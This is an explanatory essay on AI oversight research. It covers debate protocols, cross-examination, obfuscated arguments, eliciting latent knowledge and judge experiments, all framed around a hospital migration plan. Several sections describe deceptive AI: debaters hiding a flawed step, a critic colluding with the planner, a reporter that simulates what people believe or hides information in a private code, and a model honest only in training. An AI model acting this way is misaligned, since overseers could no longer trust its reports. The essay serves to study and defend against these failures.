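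The fingerprint has to come before she picks entries, because otherwise the planner could see her picks and correct only those. It works because the planner is unlikely to find a different list with the same fingerprint using any feasible amount of computing.

A single wrong drug code can kill a patient at the hospital, so an error rate of 2 per cent is too high to support the claim that everyone will be safe. Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing the question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods correct occasional slips but not a misunderstanding that most pharmacists share.

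Their method also requires a full description of the computation. The head of records would need instructions that would settle whether the plan is safe if someone had time to follow them all. She would not need to know how the planner found the plan. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people have no such instructions.

### Two systems that argue

Another way to cope with a black box is to add an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

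1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss.

In their example, two systems debate where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind, so the judge never hears a full comparison of beaches and temperatures. A system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii loses because it has abandoned its original answer.

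The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments, but they use an example about prime numbers to show why it could be true. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion. Suppose a system claims there is one more. It then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves, and at least one of these must be false. Its opponent, the *critic*, picks a false one, and the system has to split that half again. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

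The critic does the work that the random choice did in an interactive proof, which is to lead the questioner to the lie. If H is the judge's verdict on question q after the statements x₀, x₁ and so on, the system that speaks first can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is an answer x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

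Shamir's theorem shows that a single prover can do as much as debate does here. However, Chen and colleagues note that debate's result still holds when the computation consults a black box. The judge only has to answer one ordinary question at the end and never has to evaluate a formula at strange values.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train systems. After training, a system can answer without a critic present, so a user of such a planner would rely on its training unless the hospital also held a debate about this particular plan. Irving and colleagues also worried that judges might keep believing whatever they already believed, and that a debate could end on a point whose terms the judge had never seen.

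### Copies that cannot confer

A dishonest debater can avoid being caught by changing what its words mean. If the planner claims that "the old database stays available all weekend", it can mean "for reading" when the critic asks about locking and "for editing" when the critic asks about ward staff. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, found this problem in 2019 while testing debates between people about physics puzzles. They addressed it with cross-examination, in which the critic may question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued and cannot communicate with other copies. The critic can ask the same question several times and show the judge whichever answer it likes.

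The debater can then either settle every detail of its story in advance, which gives the critic a fixed account to examine, or improvise and risk contradicting itself. Unlike asking a fresh copy of the planner for a second opinion, cross-examination doesn't rely on agreement between copies as evidence. It only prevents the debater from changing its story while the critic looks for the flaw.

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. For the hospital, such a certificate might be a table with a line for each of the billion starting states. Nobody could read the whole table, but the critic could ask separate copies about different lines and compare their answers.

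### One false step in a thousand

All these results for debate assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that without such power, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Suppose the planner defends the weekend plan with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be true. One step is false, and checking any step takes a day of tests. The critic has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because similar moves have lost records before, but it doesn't know where the error is. If it checks one step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Checking 100 steps raises the chance to 1 in 10, and checking 900 still misses the error one time in ten.

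The judge cannot simply reject arguments like this, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps looks almost the same. If sound and flawed arguments were equally common, checking one step and finding it correct would raise the chance that the argument was sound from 50 to only 50.025 per cent. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the planner would say that an error is unlikely, and the critic would say that there is one somewhere.

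Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which without, in effect, finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest side might convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They could not find a similar sign of unusual difficulty in the arguments about physics.

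They also describe how to build these arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues for the sub-claim, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten independent sub-claims of this kind would be false, and the debater could use those to support almost anything without knowing which five they are.

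Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust realistic debaters only on conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They also saw that an honest expert can justifiably be 90 per cent confident about many more questions than they can answer with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. The critic in the hospital's case could therefore lose the debate despite being right about the lost records.

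### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem with *doubly-efficient debate*, which requires the planner to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so that it can't hide a false step. The critic reads every step, even if there are 1,000, and names one for the judge to check. The method uses cross-examination so that the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument.

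The theorem covers plans. It treats a proposed solution as a certificate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a plan in ordinary language as an example. If people could confirm the solution by carefully reviewing the full argument, debate can confirm it with the same number of human judgements however long the argument is. The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

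One assumption is that the planner can produce the complete argument, but the argument may be far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes this point about arguments that are short for an AI but become extremely long when rewritten for human judges. At a million steps a second, writing out a quadrillion steps would take about 32 years.

Another assumption concerns judges who do not always give the same answer. The planner then has to state how likely people are to agree with a step. If it claims that three-quarters of people would call a medical study flawed, and the critic disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares. For this version the whole check, M, must not be too sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If O and O′ are two possible patterns of human judgement, the theorem requires that

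|P(M accepts under O) − P(M accepts under O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between O and O′ on any single question. The number of judgements grows with K². It does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is not necessarily small. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. A more economical proof might need far fewer, and when judges always give the same answer, a fixed handful of judgements is enough.

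The theorem allows opinions to vary at random but takes the overall pattern of opinion as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are simply wrong about some questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a system learns from debates. It also describes cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a given judge.

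### Probabilities in place of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid writing out the whole argument. Their main change is that the critic no longer has to find the false step. It becomes an *estimator*, which only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
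3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes and states whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim, until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns more the further off the estimator's figures are, but only if it was right about the direction.

If the prover keeps halving the argument of 1,000 steps, a single step remains after ten rounds. The estimator does not know where the error is, so it gives this step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the prover says this figure is too low, it gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false. On average it gains nothing, so a dishonest prover no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

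The theorem has one part for each side. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with somewhat more computing than the prover uses. This holds even if the prover's sub-claims are hopelessly obscure. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only if two conditions hold. It must be able to answer every sub-claim correctly, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability of at most ε,

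P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

If no stable argument exists, the estimator can win even though the plan is safe. For a hospital, rejecting a safe plan is better than approving an unsafe one, but it could rule out the plans that make a capable planner useful.

The honest prover's advantage can also be small. The prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times it splits the argument. In the halving example, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so the guarantee is only 1/2,048. A judge who is wrong about one question in 100 could easily cancel that advantage. The number of sub-claims in each round, q, must also be small, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten.

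An earlier version of the theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

### How much an argument can depend on each step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator with a simpler critic. The planner splits its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The critic then either shows that the claim depends too much on individual sub-claims, in which case the planner loses, or picks one sub-claim to dispute next.

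In one example, a claim is true if most published papers support it. If the planner asserts that two-thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, then at least a quarter of the papers it counted as support don't support the claim. A critic that checks one of the counted papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching the lie. If the planner instead asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single miscounted paper could overturn it, and the critic might have to check all 50.

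The constant ρ measures this dependence. The critic can always choose its checks so that one of them has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false sub-claim.

| What the claim needs | What the planner asserts | ρ | Chance that one check exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three safeguards works | All three work | 1 | Certain |
| Most papers support it | Two-thirds do | 4 | 1 in 4 |
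| Most of 99 papers support it | 50 do | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 1,000 steps are true | All are | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average, which matters to a hospital that must get one particular weekend right. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover.

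Li and colleagues also proved that if an argument splits d times, each time with constant ρ, finding a flawed sub-claim takes roughly ρᵈ queries to human judgement. These queries include the debaters' own predictions of what people would say. No set of rules that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. For an argument with ρ = 4 that splits five times, into 99 sub-claims each time, the limit is about 1,000 queries, compared with 9.5 billion for checking everything. But the limit is also about 1,000 for the 1,000-step argument in which every step matters, so debate saves no queries in that case.

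Safety claims tend to resemble the last row of the table, because one harmed patient refutes them. The head of records could ask for a plan that depends less on each step. If every ward had a printed list of allergies and a read-only copy of the old database as well as the new system, a doctor could still find the information when one of the three failed. This removes only part of the difficulty, because each safeguard would still have to be correct for thousands of patients.

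### Critics that share the planner's errors or aims

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems that are equally able and have the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. But the two systems may share a blind spot, as models from two companies sometimes did in the finance experiment.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans have a serious flaw, and a critic finds nine flaws in ten. If it misses flaws at random, it approves 10 flawed plans along with the 900 sound ones, so an approved plan has a 1.1 per cent chance of being flawed. If neither system can recognise 20 of the flaws, and the critic finds nine in ten of the rest, it approves 28 flawed plans and the chance rises to 3 per cent. Even if the critic found all of the other 80 flaws, the chance would still be 2.2 per cent.

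A shared interest could be worse than a shared blind spot. The rules make one system's win the other's loss, but they work only if both systems care about winning. If both wanted the hospital to approve the plan, the critic could raise minor objections and then give way, and the judge would see the same debate as for a sound plan. Irving and colleagues argue that playing a series of separate zero-sum games does not change the best strategy, but their argument does not cover systems with aims outside the game.

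The secret coin can help against this. Before a debate, the head of records could toss a coin and, on heads, have a technician plant a known flaw in the plan. A critic that deliberately let real flaws through would have to tell them from planted ones or risk being caught. The test would also reveal some kinds of flaws that the critic misses by accident, but only kinds that the hospital's staff can think of.

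No rule can make two systems reveal a fact that neither of them has. If both are unaware of a queue like the one where clinical orders went missing at the VA hospital, they can debate honestly and at length without mentioning it. Barnes and Christiano had a narrower aim, that a system recommending a plan because it expects certain consequences should also tell people what those consequences are.

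## The view that answers must be tied to what the system knows

Debate and interactive proofs are designed to make false answers fail. Other researchers have started from the planner's internal calculations. If a planner can predict that a drug code will go wrong on Sunday, it must represent that fact somewhere in those calculations, even if its answers never include it. Researchers call such information *latent knowledge*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, sets out the problem of how to train a system so that its answers depend on this information.

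### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. The building has a camera and many sensors and moving parts, and its owner cannot operate them well enough to stop a skilled thief. An AI system does it for her, in three steps:

1. A *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, predicts how good the result will look to a person.
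3. A search goes through many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video looks good.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. One might keep the diamond on its pedestal, while another might let a thief swap it for a perfect copy. If the two predicted videos look the same, nothing in the search favors the first.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and the owner would then be in an arms race with her own security system. They would rather question the system about what it has predicted. To predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some sense have taken the tampering into account. So they add a *reporter*, a part of the network that shares the predictor's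 calculations and answers questions in words. The owner asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", she can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work or how the search found the plan.

A reporter like this would help the head of records with questions whose answers she has had to take on trust, but it would not make the planner right about everything. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the system understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the system has the information to know that. A wrong answer that comes from the planner's false belief about the pharmacy software would therefore not count. They also leave out borderline cases and ideas that people don't yet have. For example, the user needs to learn that the diamond is gone, but she doesn't need to understand the physics that the thief used.

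### Two ways to answer

Nobody knows the right answers to the hard questions, so nobody can train the reporter on them directly. The obvious alternative is to train it on easy ones. A weak AI operates the vault, people can see what happened, and training rewards the reporter for matching people's answers. The hope is that it will then answer hard questions honestly too.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* reads the predictor's internal state, z, and puts the relevant part into words. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space. The translator would find the point where the diamond is and turn it into "on the pedestal" or "in the thief's bag". The *human simulator* ignores most of z. It takes only the actions, a, and the predicted video, v, and works out what a person who saw them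 would believe. For a question q, the two answers are

translator: T(z, q)  simulator: H(a, v, q).

The table gives their answers to the question about the diamond.

| What the plan leads to | Can a person tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief gives up. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view. | Yes | No | No |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the camera and takes the diamond. | Yes | No | No |
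| The thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, by steps that nobody can follow. | No | No | Yes |

Only the first three plans can appear in the training data, because people have to know which answer to reward. The two reporters agree on all three but disagree on the fourth, which is the kind of plan that made the owner want to ask questions.

She also cannot find out which kind of reporter it is by asking it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the person is most likely to believe and answers "yes", which is also what a direct translator would answer.

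Even without any intent to deceive, the human simulator would count in the earlier calculation about reassuring answers as a planner that always conceals the flaws the user could not have noticed herself. Correct answers to easy questions would not reveal this, however many there were.

Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose that hospital staff label 10,000 answers and get 50 of them wrong because they trust a green tick on the screen. If the predictor is right about those 50 cases, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels in all 50. The human simulator reproduces the staff's mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, so training favours it.

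Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned both problems into theorems. They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every alternative y′,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o),

where P is the system's own probability and o is what it has observed. Their first theorem covers people who make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern. Any system that does as well as possible in such training, under all conditions, is a simulator of the people who evaluate it. In their second theorem the evaluations are perfect during training but would go wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among systems that do equally well, it may still produce the simulator.

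Under this definition of honesty, a planner that estimates a 5 per cent chance of losing some of the hospital's allergy entries can answer "no" when the head of records asks whether any will be lost, because "no" is the more probable answer. To learn of the risk, she would have to ask for the probability.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely.

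One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A direct translator seems simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on people, who stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 10 million parameters, and the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a much larger one. The penalty then selects the translator, which is honest, for the small predictor and the simulator, which is dishonest, for the large one. Researchers who tested the penalty only on the small predictor would conclude that it worked.

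Penalising slow reporters looks more promising, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues found no decisive counterexample to this method, but human reasoning about the training questions might take little computation to imitate. They found a stronger counterexample to a related method, which rewards the reporter for using only the early stages of the predictor's calculation. In it, a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that uses only the calculation up to that point can answer "safe".

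Another approach is to train the system to give consistent answers about different plans. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes one second in the first theft and half as long in each theft after that. In the tenth it takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, and a direct translator's answers about them are almost the same. The human simulator's answers change from theft in the first nine cases to a safe diamond in the tenth. Training could penalise that sudden jump.

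To do so, it needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious measure is the similarity of the predictor's internal states. This fails if the predictor stores information as something like a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the list very little but reverses a fact, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly. A dishonest reporter could also learn what the consistency checks test and choose answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues called their own argument on this last point "very far from watertight", and left open the possibility that some check would make honesty the easiest way to pass.

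People could also train the reporter on harder cases, including plans that would fool an ordinary observer. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone uses one of them to hide a theft and records the correct answer herself. An observer who checked only three others would say that the diamond was safe, and a reporter that imitated him would lose points. The technician who secretly plants a flaw in the hospital's plan is running the same kind of test. But a reporter can pass this test by imitating a person who checks all 100 weaknesses, and it would still say "safe" if the planner used a weakness that no human knows about.

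AI assistants might teach people about such weaknesses. This could fail because training a network may pick up regularities with less computing than any process that leaves people understanding them. A future version of AlphaFold, for example, might predict how a protein folds with a fraction of the computing needed by a system that can also explain why. When computing is limited, the predictor could therefore use facts that even the best-assisted person has not learned, and the reporter could answer by simulating that person.

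This applies to debate as well. Christiano and colleagues concluded that even if debate and similar methods worked as intended, they would not solve the problem, because the crucial fact might exist only in the predictor's calculations.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited proposals from other people. In early 2022 it received 197 and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes for proposals that got past every counterexample it had published so far. ARC had a new counterexample for each main type of winning proposal. Several people had suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI work out the predictor's internal state. Honest answers would do that, but the reporter could also use a private code, hiding the information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC accepted that its counterexample to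 the better versions of this idea required an extra pessimistic assumption, that such a code would be easy enough to use.

### Whether the worst case is the right test

These counterexamples show only that training *could* produce a human simulator. The predictor already has the information, and using it may be the most natural way for a network to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues themselves found this plausible. They reported that people optimistic about alignment tend to expect either that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, or that weaker systems, working on tasks people can follow, will find a solution before anyone needs it.

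*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on the first hope. It cites research in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and patterns inside a model tracked the truth even though nobody had labelled them. Its method trains a model under evaluations of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This might make the model honest, but it might also teach the model to imitate a better-informed human, which is the same failure as before. Experiments are needed to determine how truthful today's systems are in practice.

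Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case mainly because a method that works on systems about as capable as people may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to develop another. The lack of warning is a particular problem here because a human simulator fails only where people can't see the failure. They also argue that testing ideas on paper is quick. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that rely on some feature of realistic systems.

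The theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't settle the dispute. The second gives no probability, and real training methods may not be as neutral as it assumes. Perhaps they favour direct translators. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether they do, and answers to the easy questions can't show it. The hospital therefore seems to have equally good reason not to expect the worst case and not to assume the best one.

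### Theory in 2025 and 2026

None of the main proposals from these two years meets the 2021 standard, and their authors do not claim that any does. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists. He is still looking for one, using a different approach.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that separates facts from what people say about them. In its training data, "the nurse wrote that the patient has no allergies" is an observation. "The patient has no allergies" is a possible fact that might explain what the nurse wrote, and the system has to estimate its probability. The head of records would ask about the fact, not about what somebody would write. As with the counterfactual oracle, training never rewards an answer for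 its effect on its readers.

They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

When possible predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper argues, but does not prove, that R and C are small.

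Bengio and colleagues say that the problem of latent knowledge is "not fully resolved" in their design, because the system could contain information that it cannot put into words. They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a predictor could cause the harms they consider only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and such predictors should be rare. But the guarantee excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so it doesn't help much with the hospital's mistranslated drug code, where one such mistake can cause the harm. They also list requirements for separating facts from reports in the training data, but don't yet have a finished method.

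ARC now studies why networks behave as they do. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the original problem as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. According to the visitor, ARC had since organised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. The aim is to estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its calculations, at least as well as one could by running it on random examples. Running random examples is a poor way to find rare failures, such as a reporter giving a false answer once in a million questions.

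This view bears on honesty because a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers to easy questions for different reasons. Christiano explains in *returning to arc* (2026) that a researcher who understood why a model's answers were good in training could predict when they would stop being good. For example, the model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers could then train against the predicted failure, which they can't do using only answers that look identical.

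This work is still far from a planner for a hospital. One of ARC's recent projects is a contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation that people or programs could in principle find. He thinks it less likely than not that finding the explanation will take little more computation than training the network did. Overall, he puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

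## Whether questioning an AI adviser improves human judgement

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which a judge answers a factual question after hearing from an adviser who knows more. The judge usually chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, and the researchers count how often the choice is right. The head of records has a similar choice on Friday, to approve or reject, but is judging a plan rather than a fact.

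### Questioning people who had read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people question other people. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and experts. Each question was about a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the arguments of the expert, who could, and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop asking.

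In *consultancy*, the judge questioned one expert, whom the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two experts argued for opposite answers. Judges were right in 74 per cent of consultancies and 84 per cent of debates. They had almost always started with odds close to even, so questioning a single expert helped considerably, even though half the experts were lying.

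Dishonest experts still deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the judge had to think of what to ask for. The head of records has to do the same when the planner leaves an assumption off its list.

Judges were also too confident. Their score for each session was

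log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. Someone who said "50 per cent" at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debate but −1.24 in consultancy, and the extra rounds explain at most about 0.2 of that. The rest comes from confident mistakes. A judge who is 90 per cent sure scores −0.15 when right and −3.32 when wrong.

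When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference between the two methods disappeared. Judges were right 80 per cent of the time in consultancy and 78 per cent in debate. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer in consultancy. Judges rejected that answer in 87 per cent of cases, but accepted the right answer in only 74 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 argued for it.

Consultancy is closer than debate to the hospital's situation, because the head of records has one planner to question and nobody to argue against it. But the judge in consultancy knows that exactly one of two answers is right, whereas a flaw in the weekend plan could be anywhere. The judge also knows that half the advisers are lying. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems on people's ratings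 of their answers. They had half the advisers lie so that they could compare the results with debate's.

### Language models as advisers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories but more persuasive AI advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without any arguments, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate.

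Using a language model as the judge let Khan and colleagues vary how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If people respond the same way, questioning a single planner will become less reliable as planners get better at arguing, unless the user has another way to check.

The human judges' mistakes were similar to those in the earlier study. In 74 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, they could not extract the key evidence from the consultant. In 14 per cent, they agreed with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

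Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as both judges and advisers on nine tasks. In three tasks the adviser had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the adviser but was usually a weaker model. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine tasks. But judges who saw a debate clearly outperformed judges who answered alone only on the tasks with a hidden article, and even there the weakest judge did not benefit.

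Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given itself. The adviser chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of the other text questions and 71 per cent of those with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong, so their agreement was little evidence that it was right.

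Open consultancy is the better model of a planner that is usually right and sometimes sincerely mistaken. Judges did worse against a wrong adviser in open consultancy than when the researchers had assigned the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions an adviser gets wrong on its own are harder than average. The same may be true of plans, since a flaw that a capable planner misses is probably not obvious. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of oversight, also starts from open consultancy and tests whether adding something to it helps.

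### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Two later experiments gave a less favourable result for questioning one adviser. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o argued its assigned side with citations, and the judges could question it over three rounds. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent before the questioning and 60.0 per cent afterwards. With debate, it rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent.

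The average for consultancy combines two large effects that nearly cancel out. In the study, a correct adviser raised the judges' accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it from 61 to 37 per cent. About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when a wrong adviser argued against it.

Rahman and colleagues also measured judges' confidence with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and always saying "50 per cent" gives 0.25 on the usual version. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after questioning a single adviser they scored worse than if they had always said "50 per cent".

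In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The judges knew less than the adviser, but no text was hidden from them. Consultancy again made little difference: accuracy was 51 per cent before it and 49 per cent after. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the two final figures could easily be chance, but the rise within the debate group is harder to attribute to chance.

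The table collects the results for human judges. Where it gives two figures for accuracy without advice, the first is for the consultancy group and the second for the debate group.

| Study | Adviser | Without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
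| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

Consultancy helped in the experiments with stories but not in the later ones. One likely reason is that the story judges began with almost no information, so any genuine quotation helped them. Software also confirmed that the quotations were real. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, model judges became less accurate in both consultancy and debate. None of these studies ran the same comparison with people, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

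A weaker AI system may not be a better questioner than a person. In the newest study, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in judging Opus fell from 84 to 77 per cent after consultancy. Debate helped some model judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

### How often the adviser is wrong

A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong, which the researchers chose. The head of records needs a different number, which is the chance that a plan is flawed given that she has questioned the planner and approved it. Let w be the share of cases in which the adviser is wrong, a the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and b the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

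wb / (wb + (1 − w)a).

The table applies this to three of the consultancy results. The 88 per cent figure for human experts is an estimate that assumes exactly half of them were lying.

| Adviser | Accepts a right answer (a) | Accepts a wrong answer (b) | Accepted answers that are wrong if w is 50% | If w is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on stories | 74% | 13% | 15% | 1.9% |
| People, on stories | About 88% | 40% | 31% | 4.8% |
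| GPT-4o, on COVID-19 | 84% | 63% | 43% | 7.7% |

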